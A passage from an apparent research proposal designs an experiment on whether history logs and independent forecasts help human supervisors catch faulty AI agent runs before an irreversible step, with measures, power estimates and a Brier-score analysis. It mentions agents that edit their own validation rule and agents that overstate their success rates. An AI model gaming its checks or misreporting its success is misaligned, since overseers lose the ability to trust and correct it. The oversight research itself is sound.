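Supervisors decide before they see the questions, so the questions can't prompt the decision. The questions may still teach them what to look for in later runs, so the researchers should check whether the results hold in each person's first run. Asking what would have happened without an intervention keeps a correct forecast of damage from looking wrong when the supervisor prevents that damage.

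In half of the runs, including one of the unhealthy ones, participants also have to approve requests from other agents. The runs include this secondary task because, in the frigate experiments, a change table helped people who had nothing else to do but did not help people who were busy.

There are four main outcomes.

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Causal pairs in the right order, facts explained and false statements made |
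| Forecast score | Average Brier score, compared with always saying 25% |
| Timely intervention | Share of unhealthy runs in which the person postpones the step before the deadline |
| False intervention | Share of healthy runs in which the person postpones the step |

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) offers a simple way to measure intervention. Participants watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent at work. Letting the video continue counted as approval, and skipping ahead as disagreement. The researchers did not tell participants that the study was about manipulative web pages, because that would have made them more watchful. The proposed experiment should likewise not mention hidden faults, but its simulation, unlike a video, has to respond when someone postpones the deletion.

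The check for overconfidence compares how sure people were with how often they were right. Someone who never intervenes will be right in six runs out of eight, so an overall comparison could make a careless person look well calibrated. The most useful measure is how confident people were when they let an unhealthy run through. *Looks Fine to Me* compared correct outputs and silent defects with visible failures. A few visible failures would be worth adding here too, because a participant who misses them is probably not paying attention, whatever the display.

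With 90 people per display, each display would have 180 unhealthy runs. If each person's two unhealthy runs were independent, this sample would give about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in timely intervention from 40% to 55%. Detecting the effect of the secondary task would require more people, because each person sees only one unhealthy run under each workload. The Magentic-UI, Atlas and AgentGUI studies were far too small to answer a question like this.

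The experiment should also use an independent forecast whose accuracy the researchers have measured, because agents tend to be poor judges of their own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found agents that predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. Newer models have the same problem in *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, where every model's average forecast exceeded its average hidden score by between 13 and 40 points. However, some of the strongest models in *rTaste* gave probabilities that were too low. The experiment should include some runs where the independent forecast is wrong.

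### What each result would mean

If the history display increases timely interventions and leaves false ones unchanged, it has helped people tell good runs from bad ones. If both increase by the same amount, it has only made people more cautious, and an instruction to postpone when in doubt might have worked as well. Some extra caution may be worth the delay before an irreversible step, but that doesn't show that the history was informative.

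People might reconstruct the run well but still fail to intervene because they didn't recognise that it called for action, or recognised it too late. Showing them more history would not help, but stating the consequences more clearly might. People who intervene well but reconstruct poorly may have picked up a cue in the display, such as the word "unapproved", without following the sequence of events. Relying on that cue would be enough for these runs but could fail on a fault that lacks it.

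Adding the forecast might improve only participants' forecast scores. The first check is whether participants just repeated the number on the screen. If they did, their scores will nearly match the display's own. The runs with a wrong forecast show whether participants kept using the history to judge it. If they intervene in time less often than the history group in those runs, the forecast has replaced the supervisor's judgment.

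If the display's advantage disappears under the secondary task, it would suit people returning to a single run, such as the supervisor at 07:00, but not someone approving actions for several agents. If confidence rises in cases where supervisors miss faults, as it did in the third Magentic-UI study, the display could do harm even if it slightly improved decisions overall.

The snapshot group provides a check on the experiment itself. Participants in that group who never open the log cannot tell the two versions apart, so they should postpone the step equally often in both. If they don't, the runs contain a clue the researchers overlooked.

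### When the agent deserves the credit

A good forecast score may reflect a predictable agent more than a good display. Suppose an event happens with true probability q and a supervisor always gives p. The average Brier score is then

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part is the supervisor's error, which an honest, accurate forecast reduces to zero. The second part comes from the agent's variability, and a supervisor who knows only q can't reduce it. If an agent edits its validation rule in 2% of runs and a supervisor thinks it does so in 10%, the score is 0.026. If another agent edits the rule in 40% of runs, a supervisor who knows the rate exactly scores 0.24, about nine times worse. Comparing the two scores would make the less accurate supervisor look better. Researchers should compare displays only on the same agent and the same runs, and repeat the experiment with other agents before claiming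 that a display works in general.

*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) shows that how well people predict an algorithm depends heavily on the algorithm itself. In the study, 1,250 people viewed a social media feed ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without any explanation, and then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. People did best when the algorithm followed a familiar concept that formed a single idea, and applied it much as a person would. When any of these three conditions failed, predictions were close to random. People could easily predict some algorithms built on language models, but not some that only counted words. An agent that always stops and asks when records fail would be similarly predictable with almost any display.

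Rare events are also hard to score. If agents edit the rule in 3 runs out of 100, a supervisor who always predicts 0% gets an average score of 0.030, and one who always predicts the correct rate gets 0.029. The scores are nearly the same, although only the second supervisor has a reason to look for the edit. This is why the proposed experiment makes a quarter of the runs unhealthy, far more than a supervisor would normally see. Participants may be more alert than they would be at work, so the rate of timely intervention is likely to be higher in the experiment.
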